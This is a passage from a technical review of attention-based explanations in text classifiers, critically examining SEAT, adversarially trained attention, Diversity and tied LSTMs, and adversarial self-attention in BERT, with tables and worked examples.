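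Most of the movement in these rows therefore probably comes from something other than the noise. It may come from another source of randomness during testing, for instance if the program was still switching off random units, as is common in training. Whatever that other cause is, the higher JSD of Attention AT would still be a sign of less stable attention, but not of a response to tiny changes in a word.

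### Synonyms

Hu and colleagues also replaced one randomly chosen word in each text with its closest synonym, using only BERT. Attention AT seems to do much better than vanilla attention. Its JSD on Emotion is 0.082, against 0.628 for vanilla attention, and it is far lower on the other three datasets. Attention iAT also does much better, with values between 0.081 and 0.147.

This comparison is probably invalid. The next table puts the synonym results beside those for embedding noise of 0.05.

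| BERT, JSD | Vanilla, synonym | Vanilla, noise | Attention AT, synonym | Attention AT, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.628 | 0.193 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| SST | 0.315 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Hate | 0.491 | 0.193 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.585 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

Attention AT's JSD and TVD values are identical to three decimal places in the two tests. The other trained methods' values also match, apart from rounding, and only the vanilla row differs. When Hu and colleagues replaced two or three words instead of one, the JSD and TVD of every method except vanilla stayed exactly the same. Replacing a word and adding noise to an embedding are different operations, so real measurements would not agree this closely.

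The most likely explanation is that someone copied the noise results into the synonym tables, or filled both from the same file. If so, the drop from 0.628 to 0.082 compares vanilla attention under synonyms with Attention AT under noise. When both are measured under noise, Attention AT's advantage on Emotion is smaller (0.082, against 0.193 for vanilla attention), and on Rotten Tomatoes it disappears.

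The only other synonym result is for the sentence about the horrible film, in which Hu and colleagues replaced two words. Attention AT's JSD was 0.004, compared with 0.012 for vanilla attention, but the probability of "negative" fell from 99.9% to 43.2%, almost as low as the vanilla network's 40.8%. Attention AT also had the lower JSD when they tested the same sentence with a new seed and with embedding noise. They conclude from the noise example that Attention AT stabilises attention but not predictions, which is the reverse of what their averages show. One sentence is not much evidence against twelve averages, but the contradiction adds to the doubt about the tables.

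### Do the highlighted words matter more?

Hu and colleagues also compared comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted probability when the highlighted words are deleted. Attention AT and Attention iAT each raised it above the vanilla value in six of twelve settings. Sufficiency, the fall when only the highlighted words remain, improved in five settings with Attention AT and six with Attention iAT. These results are about what one would expect if the training had no consistent effect on whether attention highlights the words that matter to the prediction.

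The individual comprehensiveness values are erratic, and many are above the measure's maximum of 1. With the RNN on Hate, comprehensiveness rises from 0.009 for vanilla attention to 2.493 for Attention AT, while with the LSTM on SST it falls from 5.182 to 2.129. The vanilla RNN on Emotion has values of 3.281, 0.004 and 0.006 at three noise settings, although they should be the same because deleting words involves no noise. The main table also labels this dataset "IMDB", but the numbers match those for Emotion in the appendix, and IMDB is not one of the four datasets in the experiments.

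With BERT, vanilla attention and Attention AT both have a comprehensiveness of at most 0.004 on every dataset, so deleting the words with the highest attention weights barely changes the prediction.

### How SEAT works

SEAT tries to replace vanilla attention with weights that give nearly the same prediction, share most of the top words and keep the prediction steady when something disturbs them. Hu and colleagues turn these three conditions into one training objective. Writing $a$ for the vanilla weights of a text and $a^*$ for the new ones, training minimises the average over texts of

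$$D_1\big(\hat y(a^*), \hat y(a)\big) + \lambda_1 \max_{\|\delta\| \le R} D_2\big(\hat y(a^*), \hat y(a^* + \delta)\big) + \lambda_2\, \mathcal L_{\text{top-}k}(a, a^*)$$

The first term keeps the prediction close to that of the vanilla network. The middle term penalises how much the prediction changes under the most harmful disturbance $\delta$ of the new weights within a limit $R$. The last term keeps the top words the same. Both $D_1$ and $D_2$ are cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Hu and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1000$.

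This is called a min-max problem because each training step contains an inner search for the worst $\delta$ and an outer update that reduces the damage. The inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from some initial disturbance.
2. Compute the gradient of $D_2$ with respect to $\delta$ and take a small step in the direction that increases $D_2$.
3. If $\delta$ is now longer than $R$, replace it with the nearest disturbance within the limit.
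4. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Attention AT takes only one such step, so it can miss the worst disturbance when the limit is large. But SEAT's printed formula averages the gradient over a batch of texts, which would give every text the same $\delta$. The third weight, for example, belongs to a different word in each text, so a shared $\delta$ would be much milder than the worst one for each text.

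The middle term closely resembles Attention VAT. Both compare the clean prediction with a disturbed one and need no label. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that does not depend on $\delta$, so both methods search for the same kind of worst case. Unlike Attention VAT, SEAT disturbs the weights after the softmax, searches in several steps, and keeps its result close to a vanilla network's.

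The top-$k$ overlap itself is unsuitable for training because it jumps when a word enters or leaves the top $k$ and is otherwise constant, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. Hu and colleagues therefore use a substitute:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{top-}k}(a, a^*) = \frac{1}{2k}\Big(\sum_{t \in S} |a_t - a^*_t| + \sum_{t \in S^*} |a^*_t - a_t|\Big)$$

where $S$ contains the top $k$ words of the vanilla weights and $S^*$ those of the new ones. For example, take $k = 2$, vanilla weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and new weights of (0.4, 0.1, 0.35, 0.15). The vanilla weights favour the first two words and the new ones favour the first and third. The first sum is 0.1 + 0.2, the second is 0.1 + 0.25, and the loss is 0.65/4, or about 0.16. Moving the new weights towards the vanilla ones lowers it smoothly.

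This substitute is stricter than the overlap because it penalises any difference in the top weights, even when the words are the same. With $k = 7$, it covers more than a third of a typical SST sentence and probably most of its attention. Hu and colleagues report that the true overlap with vanilla attention reached 93% on SST and Rotten Tomatoes. SEAT therefore keeps most of vanilla attention's top words, whether or not they are good explanations. Hu and colleagues consider this tie to vanilla attention an advantage over Attention AT, which lacks it and so, in their view, cannot guarantee that its weights remain explanatory.

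### What the stability condition leaves out

The middle term concerns the prediction, not the movement of the weights. In fact, in the simplest case it hardly depends on the weights at all. Suppose the network has two labels and a linear output layer, as in the formula that Hu and colleagues give. The log-odds are $\sum_t a^*_t s_t$, where $s_t$ is the evidence at position $t$. Adding $\delta$ to the weights changes the log-odds by $\sum_t \delta_t s_t$, and the largest possible change is

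$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le R} \sum_t \delta_t s_t = R\,\|s\|_2$$

This expression does not contain $a^*$, so if the evidence is (0, 0, 4) and $R$ is 0.1, the worst disturbance changes the log-odds by 0.4 whether the attention is on the first word, the third word or spread evenly. A network can reduce this change only by altering the evidence, through its encoder or output layer. It can also make its prediction more confident, so that the same change in log-odds has less effect on the probability. Neither adjustment makes the attention weights change less when a word is replaced by a synonym.

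Hu and colleagues' argument that resistance to disturbed attention implies resistance to new seeds, noise and synonyms therefore applies, at best, to the prediction.

In the preprint's abstract, this condition is that a slight disturbance should not change the prediction distribution too much. The abstract of Hu and colleagues' 2023 conference version extends this to "the attention and prediction distribution." The formal condition is the same in both versions and covers only predictions, not attention.

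### Why does SEAT's attention barely move?

SEAT nevertheless had by far the lowest JSD in every setting. With the smallest noise, its JSD ranged from about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with 0.002 to 0.060 for vanilla attention. It also had the lowest TVD in all twelve settings, though often by a small margin. On SST with the RNN, for example, its TVD was 1.099 and Word AT's was 1.130. SEAT's F1 score was never more than 0.008 below vanilla attention's.

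A JSD of $10^{-8}$ corresponds to moving about 0.00005 of the total attention from one word to another in a 19-word sentence with equal weights. Two of SEAT's values at larger noise settings are slightly negative, which is impossible for a JSD and must be due to rounding. The attention is therefore constant to within about the precision of the calculation.

To find the cause, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the objective and tested each version on SST with noise of 0.01:

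| Terms in the objective | RNN: JSD | RNN: TVD | LSTM: JSD | LSTM: TVD | BERT: JSD | BERT: TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla attention | 0.025 | 21.5 | 0.059 | 20.4 | 0.140 | 2.62 |
| With the stability term | 0.017 | 1.97 | 0.033 | 1.21 | 0.114 | 0.06 |
| With the top-$k$ loss | 0.00000008 | 3.00 | 0.030 | 1.75 | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| With both | 0.00000007 | 1.28 | 0.028 | 1.10 | 0.0000002 | 0.03 |

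The stability term mainly stabilizes the prediction, as the algebra suggests, and barely affects the attention. In the RNN, the top-$k$ loss alone reduces the JSD to almost zero. This makes little sense, because the loss only trains the new weights to match the vanilla ones, so their JSD should be close to the vanilla weights' 0.025.

The LSTM columns are even harder to interpret. The complete method has a JSD of 0.028 here but 0.00000016 in the appendix, for the same network, dataset and noise. The row with only the stability term has exactly the same JSD, TVD and F1 score as Word AT in the appendix, and the row with only the top-$k$ loss matches Attention AT on the same three measures, so some of these rows may belong to other methods. If the row with the stability term is labelled correctly, it is the closest thing here to a test of Attention VAT.

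The algorithm as printed may explain the tiny JSD values. It applies gradient descent to the weights $a^*$ themselves, not to parameters that compute the weights from the words. If the program stored a separate list of weights for each text, noise in the embeddings could not change them, and the JSD would be zero by construction. But Hu and colleagues write that the weights are a function of the input, so the printed update may only be shorthand.

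SEAT's attention might also be stable because it hardly responds to the input. Uniform attention has a JSD of zero for that reason, and so would attention that depends only on a word's position. The 93% overlap with vanilla attention is evidence against this, since chance would give only about 37%. This could be tested by replacing "horrible" with "wonderful" instead of "terrible". If the weights stayed constant to seven decimal places under that change, they could not explain what the network read.

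SEAT also had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all twelve settings. Hu and colleagues take this as confirmation that stability makes attention more faithful. But if SEAT highlights nearly the same words as vanilla attention and makes nearly the same predictions, deleting those words should have nearly the same effect. On SST with BERT, comprehensiveness instead rises from 0.003 to 0.497. The rest of the network must respond differently to missing words, and this explains the higher score better than an improved heat map does.

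### SEAT and the random seed

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the seed only for vanilla attention and SEAT, both with the RNN. They trained each with several seeds and chose one network as the base. For each test text, they recorded the largest JSD between the base network's attention weights and those of the other networks. Vanilla attention had many large divergences on SST and Hate. SEAT's divergences were closer to zero on SST, Hate and Rotten Tomatoes.

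Every SEAT network imitates a vanilla network, but Hu and colleagues do not specify whether all the seeds imitated the same one. If they did, their attention would agree because they had the same teacher, and the test would show little about training randomness. If each seed had its own vanilla teacher, SEAT should have inherited most of the teachers' disagreement, so the improvement would be more impressive but also harder to explain.

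The only result across seeds for Attention AT comes from the film sentence, where its JSD was 0.005, compared with 0.008 for vanilla attention. Weight averaging has much stronger support from Madhyastha and Jain's experiments.

### Later work by the same group

In *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended SEAT and added a second definition, SEAT++, to make the interpretation itself more stable under disturbances. This addition supports the view that SEAT's original condition covered predictions but not attention. They report that both methods are more stable than the alternatives on the same three kinds of network, with almost no loss of accuracy.

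The group's method for images, from *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023), puts the requirement on attention directly. It adds random noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and then applies an ordinary transformer. The method guarantees a required overlap $\beta$ in the set of top-$k$ attention weights, so at least $\lfloor (1-\beta)k \rfloor + 1$ of the top $k$ would have to change before the attention counts as unstable. With $k = 10$ and $\beta = 0.75$, at least three would have to change. This guarantee is much closer to what a reader of a heat map needs than a condition on the prediction.

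In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to networks that compute attention over connected items, such as researchers who have written papers together. Their test is also harder to pass than one that uses random noise. They add 20 new items with 20 random connections to the graph, then use projected gradient descent to choose the new items' features to do the most damage. They report that their method keeps attention more stable than ordinary training. But as in SEAT, the new attention must preserve the most important features of the vanilla attention, so it also keeps vanilla attention's mistakes.

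Hu and colleagues' original comparison does not include Attention VAT or Attention iVAT. All four of its datasets have two labels, and with two labels AT and VAT disturb the attention scores along the same line. Without extra text, Attention VAT would therefore probably behave much like Attention AT, with steadier predictions but not necessarily steadier weights. Adding unlabelled text could change this, since the network would train on many more sentences. To find out, someone would have to train vanilla attention, Attention AT and Attention VAT from the same ten or more seeds and compare their weights on texts where replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change the prediction.

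## If predictions resist changes in attention, can attention still explain them?

Attention can still explain the predictions if they resist changes because the important words have much higher attention scores than the others. If they resist changes because the hidden states all carry the same evidence, the attention weights have no effect on the predictions and cannot explain them. Attention AT and Attention VAT reward both outcomes, and Kitada and Iyatomi's results do not show which one their networks learned.

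### How the training goal conflicts with the test

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, moving it to very different words should change the output. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) agree in *Staying True to Your Word*. They consider it an advantage for a network to have predictions that change easily with the attention weights, because fewer heat maps are then compatible with each prediction. With Attention VAT, Kitada and Iyatomi instead train the model to keep its prediction when the attention scores are disturbed. Attention AT has much the same effect, since it rewards the correct label both with and without the disturbance.

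This suggests the following argument:

1. Attention explains a prediction only if changing the attention changes the prediction.
2. Attention AT and Attention VAT train the prediction not to change when the attention changes.
3. So the better this training works, the less the attention explains.

The same training raises the correlation between attention weights and gradients, but that doesn't refute the argument. When the encoder processes each word separately and the attention is held fixed, a word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. If each word's evidence is also equally sensitive to that word's embedding, the correlation is 1. It is 1 even when all the words supply the same amount of evidence, so that no change in attention could affect the prediction.

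The argument has a gap, because "changing the attention" means different things in its two premises. The test replaces the weights with very different ones, while the training changes the scores by a limited amount. A network's predictions could stay the same under the limited change and still shift under the replacement.

### Sharper scores or even evidence

The three-word example from earlier for Attention AT shows both outcomes. Its attention scores are (0, 0, 1) and its evidence is (0, 0, 4). The worst disturbance of length 1 lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.909 to 0.758, which is a KL divergence of 0.076.

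Training can reduce that divergence by raising the third score from 1 to 4. The third word then has 96% of the attention, the same disturbance lowers its share only to 89%, and the divergence falls to 0.001. Some of the improvement comes from greater confidence, since the probability of the correct label rises to 0.979. But even if the third word's evidence fell to 2.39, restoring the original probability, the divergence would be only 0.0014.

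Training can also leave the scores unchanged and give each of the three words evidence of 2.305. The probability then stays at 0.909 whatever the attention weights are, and the divergence is exactly zero.

| | Original network | Sharper scores | Even evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |
| KL divergence under the disturbance | 0.076 | 0.001 | 0 |
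| Change in probability when the first and third weights swap | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Change in probability with equal weights | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Probability from each word alone | 0.50, 0.50, 0.98 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.98 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.91 |
| Largest JSD that changes the probability by at most 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

The network with sharper scores resists the small disturbance far better than the original, yet swapping its attention weights changes the prediction more than twice as much. It does better on both tests, so the argument's conclusion does not follow. The conclusion is correct for the network with even evidence, because its prediction no longer depends on where the attention goes. Its heat map is nevertheless identical to the original's and highlights the third word.

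The tests in the last four rows of the table can separate the two outcomes. They are shuffling the weights, setting them all equal, passing each hidden state through the output layer alone, and running Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. Accuracy, the heat map, divergence under small disturbances and correlation with gradients can't separate them. The output-layer test is the most direct because it gives a probability from each word alone, which measures how evenly the evidence is spread. Shuffling can't help when the weights are already equal, because it changes nothing. Tutek and Šnajder ran into this in early trials, when one form of attention settled on equal weights every time until they changed how they initialised it.

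A network can pass all these tests and still have a misleading heat map. For example, a recurrent encoder could gather the evidence from a whole review in the hidden state at the final full stop, and attention could then concentrate there. Moving the weight elsewhere would change the prediction, but the heat map would highlight the full stop. To detect this, researchers also have to delete words from the text or compare the heat map with the words people mark.

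Actual training probably produces a mixture of both outcomes, as the earlier calculation for this example suggests.

### What supporters of the training can reply

Kitada and Iyatomi define the disturbance used in training as small and bounded, and supporters can point out that the test instead changes the attention completely. But whether a disturbance is small depends on the gaps between the scores. In the original three-word network, swapping the first and third weights takes a disturbance of length 1.41, not much more than the length of 1 used in training. With sharper scores, the same swap takes a disturbance of length 5.66.

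Kitada and Iyatomi chose the limit $\epsilon$ from a range of 0.01 to 30. At 30, the disturbance in the three-word example would close a gap of nearly 37 points between the third score and the others, so sharper scores would protect the network only if the gap were wider. Evidence spread evenly across the words protects it at any $\epsilon$. In an 18-word sentence, a disturbance of length 30 typically moves each score by about 7 points, and a difference of 7 points multiplies the ratio of two attention weights by about 1,100. The reply is therefore reasonable for networks trained near the lower end of the range. Near the upper end, the disturbance may move nearly all the attention to a few words that the network would otherwise have ignored, and training then rewards the network for putting evidence in those words.

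A second reply is that Attention AT makes the test more trustworthy, though it does not make the network more likely to pass. Wiegreffe and Pinter object to detaching the weights from the rest of the network, but their objection is weaker after Attention AT because the network has learned to predict from weights other than its own. The network also comes closer to meeting Madsen and colleagues' condition of validity. If it keeps its prediction when someone alters the weights, nobody can dismiss the result as a reaction to unfamiliar input. However, this reply covers only disturbances like those in training, which are limited by $\epsilon$ and point in a harmful direction. A random shuffle could be much larger.

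Steadier predictions might also depend on features that people recognise. Kitada and Iyatomi expected cleaner attention because of earlier reports that adversarially trained networks capture human-like features. The analogy is loose, though, because disturbing the attention scores leaves every word and hidden state intact. No feature of the text becomes less reliable, as it can when the input itself is disturbed and the network learns to stop relying on a fragile detail.

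The human rationales for film reviews provide better support. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.326 for vanilla attention, 0.349 for Word VAT and 0.403 for Kitada and Iyatomi's Attention VAT. This would be hard to explain if the evidence were completely even across words, because the gradient of the ordinary loss would be zero for every score and would not steer attention towards the important words. The evidence must have been uneven for at least part of the training, but it could have become more even later, after the attention had settled on sensible words.

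The choice of unlabelled text also seems to affect attention, though it hardly affects accuracy. When Kitada and Iyatomi picked news sentences whose average word embeddings were close to those of the labelled texts, the correlation between attention and gradients on SST rose from 0.901 to 0.941 for Attention iVAT, while the F1 score rose only from 83.22 to 83.26. This is only weak support for the reply, since the correlation can also be high when the evidence is spread evenly.

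### Making the hidden states less alike

Other researchers have tried to prevent even evidence directly. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, traced the weak effect of attention to hidden states that point in nearly the same direction. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text:

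$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the states point the same way, so their weighted sum must point that way too, whatever the weights are. In ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 on 14 tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

Punctuation also received a disproportionate share of the attention. On Yelp reviews, it made up 11.0% of the text but received 28.6% of the attention. On Amazon reviews, it made up 10.5% of the text and received 34.0% of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the hidden states summarise the whole context instead of representing their own words, so even a full stop's hidden state could contain information about the rest of the review.

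They tried two remedies. The Orthogonal LSTM changes the encoder itself. It computes a provisional state $\hat h_t$ in the usual way, then removes the part that lies along the mean $m_t$ of the previous states:

$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top m_t}{m_t^\top m_t}\, m_t$$

The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary encoder but adds conicity to the loss, weighted by 0.5 on most datasets. Training therefore penalizes similar hidden states as well as wrong predictions. The next table compares the Diversity LSTM with an ordinary LSTM. Its accuracy columns also include a network that computes attention without a recurrent encoder.

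| Dataset | Conicity: ordinary | Conicity: diversity | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: diversity | Accuracy: no recurrent encoder | Correlation with gradients: ordinary | Correlation with gradients: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.29 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.60 | 95.40 | 92.85 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
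| Amazon | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.73 | 92.90 | 87.88 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.12 | 78.23 | 76.96 | 75.35 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Quora (paraphrased questions) | 0.59 | 0.04 | 78.74 | 78.40 | 77.78 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.07 | 58.19 | 37.40 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The Diversity LSTM usually loses a point or two of accuracy, and almost five on the CNN questions. On SST it does no better than the network without a recurrent encoder, so making it more transparent removed the whole benefit of processing words in context. On Yelp, Amazon and CNN it keeps most of that benefit.

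The predictions also became more sensitive to attention. Shuffling the weights changed the output substantially in the Diversity and Orthogonal LSTMs, but barely changed the ordinary LSTM's output on several datasets. When Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states in order of attention weight, the two modified LSTMs generally changed their decisions after far fewer removals than the ordinary one. Decisions changed more slowly in paraphrase detection, which they attribute to the need to read both questions in full. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM changed its decision quickly, because its attention already tended to fall on the answer.

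The correlation with gradients rose on 13 of the 14 tasks. Attention iAT also raised it on all ten of Kitada and Iyatomi's datasets, although it trains predictions to be less sensitive to changes in attention. Models trained with opposite goals can therefore show the same gain, so the gain doesn't show whether a prediction depends on its attention weights. For the vanilla model on SST, Kitada and Iyatomi's AT study reports a correlation of 0.652, while the VAT study reports 0.852. Mohankumar and colleagues' ordinary LSTM had a correlation of 0.71, which is closer to the AT study's figure.

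Another test measured how much attention went to a small set of words from which the network could still predict the label. A separate program was trained to select these words. On SST, their share of the attention rose from 35% to 62%, even though they fell from 24% to 17.5% of the text. On Amazon, their share of the attention rose from 35% to 40%, but they grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the attention per selected word fell.

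People preferred the Diversity LSTM's attention heat maps to the ordinary LSTM's. Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two on 200 texts from each of four datasets, with three people judging each text. They chose the Diversity LSTM's map for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews, 62.2% of the SNLI pairs, 88.4% of the Quora questions and 99.0% of the simplest bAbI questions. Punctuation's share of attention on Yelp fell from 28.6% to 3.1%, which probably made the choice easier. The annotators worked in-house, and their preferences are evidence only that the maps are plausible.

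Conicity is an indirect measure of whether attention matters. It depends on the directions of the hidden states and ignores their lengths, so two states that point the same way can supply very different evidence if one is much longer. States can also differ only along dimensions that the output layer ignores, which lowers conicity even though every word still supplies the same evidence. The shuffling and removal results are therefore more convincing than the drop in conicity.

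### Tying the hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder blame the training objective. A classifier only has to get the label right, so nothing requires the hidden state at "film" to retain any information about the word "film". They tried four ways to keep each state close to its word in a bidirectional LSTM:

- **Concatenation** appends the word's embedding to its hidden state.
- **A residual connection** adds the embedding to the hidden state.
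- **Tying** penalises the distance between the hidden state and the embedding $e_t$.
- **Masked language modelling** hides 15% of the words at random and trains the encoder to predict them from the rest, alongside the main task.

The penalty for tying is

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|h_t - e_t\|_2^2$$

where $\delta$ sets its strength. Tying makes even evidence harder to achieve because the embedding of a neutral word such as "the" is the same in good and bad reviews. A hidden state that stays close to it has little room for the label.

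Tutek and Šnajder then changed the weights of the trained networks. They also computed the probability of the predicted label from each hidden state alone, and averaged it over the words of correctly classified texts. If most words are neutral, this average should be near 0.5. The results are means of five runs with the same attention formula that Kitada and Iyatomi use:

| Dataset | F1: ordinary | F1: tied | Drop when shuffled: ordinary | Drop when shuffled: tied | Average probability per word: ordinary | Average probability per word: tied |
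|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 0.712 | 0.586 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 0.887 | 0.615 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 0.811 | 0.577 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 0.625 | 0.533 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 0.568 | 0.531 |

On some datasets, ordinary training already spreads the evidence fairly evenly across hidden states. On AG News, a single hidden state gives the right label an average probability of 0.887, so it hardly matters which state gets the most attention. In one SST sentence that Tutek and Šnajder plotted, most words in the ordinary network had nearly the same probability as the final prediction. Tying moved the neutral words back towards 0.5. F1 fell by at most 1.2 points in the table, and shuffling the attention weights did three to four times as much damage as before on every dataset except Anemia.

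Some of the drops make attention look more important than it is. With equal weights, the tied network's F1 score on IMDB fell by 56.2 points to about 31, whereas random guessing would score about 50 on such balanced data. The network must have labelled most reviews negative, probably because it treats neutral words as slightly negative and these small biases add up when all words are weighted equally. A network could fail this way even if its attention had not picked out the right words.

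Keeping information about the word in the hidden state was not enough to make predictions sensitive to changes in attention. Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which rose on SST from 2.32 in the ordinary network to 4.87 with tying and 5.06 with the residual connection. Yet they report that the residual network behaved much like the one with concatenation, where shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score by only 4.7 points, about as much as in the ordinary network. The residual connection and concatenation both add the word to the hidden state but leave in the information from its context, which the output layer can still use. Tying also restricts the information from context.

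The benefit may shrink in deeper networks. In preliminary experiments, Tutek and Šnajder set the attention weights equal and found that an LSTM without regularisation lost only 1.2 points on IMDB with three layers, compared with 10.0 with one. The tied network's drop shrank from 56.2 points with one layer to 7.6 with three. The masked version's drop grew instead, and with three layers it lost its entire F1 score, so Tutek and Šnajder advise caution about these results. They also do not claim that their methods make attention a reliable explanation, since most of the datasets lack human rationales to check it against.

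### The missing test of Attention AT and Attention VAT

Neither of Kitada and Iyatomi's studies reports a search for alternative attention weights on the networks they trained. Their results therefore don't show whether adversarial training makes such weights easier or harder to find.

Tutek and Šnajder tested their own methods much as Wiegreffe and Pinter had, by training a second network whose attention diverged from the first's. With masked language modelling, the second network generally had to change the predictions more to achieve the same difference in attention. They drew few conclusions from this. A network that learns to repeat another's mistakes will probably rely on similar patterns, which limits how far its attention can move. And unless we know which words are good evidence, we can't tell whether different attention is misleading or reflects a second valid reason for the prediction.

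Jain and Wallace's original search would be simple to run on a network trained with Attention AT, because it changes only the attention weights, needs no retraining, and both groups have released their code. If adversarial training mostly sharpens the scores, the search should find only weights close to the originals, as in the three-word example. If it mostly evens out the evidence, the search should find very different weights for most texts. Also reporting the average probability per word would show whether the evidence had become more even.

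Researchers could also combine Attention AT with tying. The tying penalty would discourage the network from spreading evidence over neutral words, so the network would have to resist disturbances mainly through sharper scores. If the gains in accuracy and correlation survived, they would give much stronger support to the claim that adversarial training makes attention informative. If they disappeared, the original gains probably came from spreading evidence evenly over the words.

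## Does any of this hold for transformers and large language models?

Adversarial training can make transformers more accurate under attack, but there is little evidence that it makes their attention weights more stable or informative. Kitada and Iyatomi left transformers to future work, and Hu and colleagues' BERT results concern an extra attention layer on top of BERT, not the attention inside it. Other researchers have since trained transformers to withstand perturbations to self-attention or penalised its sensitivity, but they mostly measured the effect on predictions. Studies from 2026 also raise doubts about whether attention in language models can be interpreted.

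### Many attention maps instead of one

In a transformer, every word has its own attention weights over the text. The network turns the current vector $x_i$ of word $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using three learned matrices. The score that word $i$ gives to word $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns each word's scores into its attention weights $a_{ij}$. Each layer does this several times in parallel, with different matrices, in units called heads. It then adds the results to the word's vector:

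$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} \sum_j a^{(h)}_{ij}\, v^{(h)}_j$$

The matrix $W_O^{(h)}$ converts the output of head $h$ back to the format of $x_i$. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For an 18-word sentence, the recurrent classifier has 18 attention weights, whereas BERT has 144 × 18 × 18, or 46,656.

Even in a single head, a large weight does not always mean a large contribution, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector. A comma with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while "waste", with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, contributes one of length 0.5.

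The $x_i$ at the start of the sum is the residual connection, which carries the word's vector past the attention unchanged. Some of the evidence can therefore bypass the attention in any given transformer layer, whereas all of it has to go through the weighted sum in the recurrent classifier. Other heads can also supply the same evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reviews experiments in which researchers switched off individual heads. Many heads were dispensable, including some with easily interpretable patterns, and some backup heads became active only when another head was missing.

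A transformer has more ways than a recurrent network to keep its prediction stable when its attention is disturbed. It can learn similar value vectors for all the words, rely on the residual connection, or develop backup heads. Each of these makes the attention weights less informative about the prediction.

The direction of a disturbance also matters more when there are more scores. For an 18-word sentence, small random noise has about 24% of the worst-case effect in the recurrent classifier but only about 0.5% in BERT, where it is spread over 46,656 scores. Random noise should therefore be a much weaker substitute for an adversarial disturbance in BERT than it was in Kitada and Iyatomi's networks.

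### Training against masked attention

*Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) applied adversarial training to every attention layer of BERT and two related transformers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The method, adversarial self-attention (ASA), uses a mask that sets selected attention weights to zero by adding $-\infty$ to their scores. The softmax then divides the attention among the remaining words.

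ASA doesn't compute a separate gradient to find the worst mask for each text. Every layer instead contains a small additional component that learns to choose the mask. This component computes its own queries and keys from the layer's input, multiplies them as ordinary attention does, and converts each result into a decision to keep or mask. It learns to maximise

$$\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x,\mu)\big) - \tau\,\|\mu\|_1$$

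Here $p(x)$ is the prediction with ordinary attention, $p(x,\mu)$ is the prediction with the mask $\mu$, and $\|\mu\|_1$ is the number of masked weights. The coefficient $\tau$ keeps the component from masking everything. The printed formula adds the last term, which fits this description only if that term counts the unmasked weights. The rest of the network learns to minimise the divergence along with its ordinary loss. Like Attention VAT, ASA compares a clean prediction with a disturbed one, but it removes weights entirely instead of changing the scores slightly.

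Across seven tasks, ASA raised BERT's average score from 76.4 to 77.6 and RoBERTa's from 79.7 to 81.0. Wu and colleagues also compared it with simpler ways of masking attention, and with FreeLB, a method that disturbs word embeddings. The table shows BERT's results in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Training | PAWS-QQP (paraphrases) | HellaSWAG (choosing a continuation) | WNUT-17 (rare names) |
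|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 39.7 | 47.8 |
| Masking the highest weights | 84.6 | 39.9 | 47.3 |
| Random masking | 86.1 | 40.5 | 48.2 |
| ASA | 87.7 | 40.8 | 49.8 |
| FreeLB | 86.3 | 39.6 | not tested |

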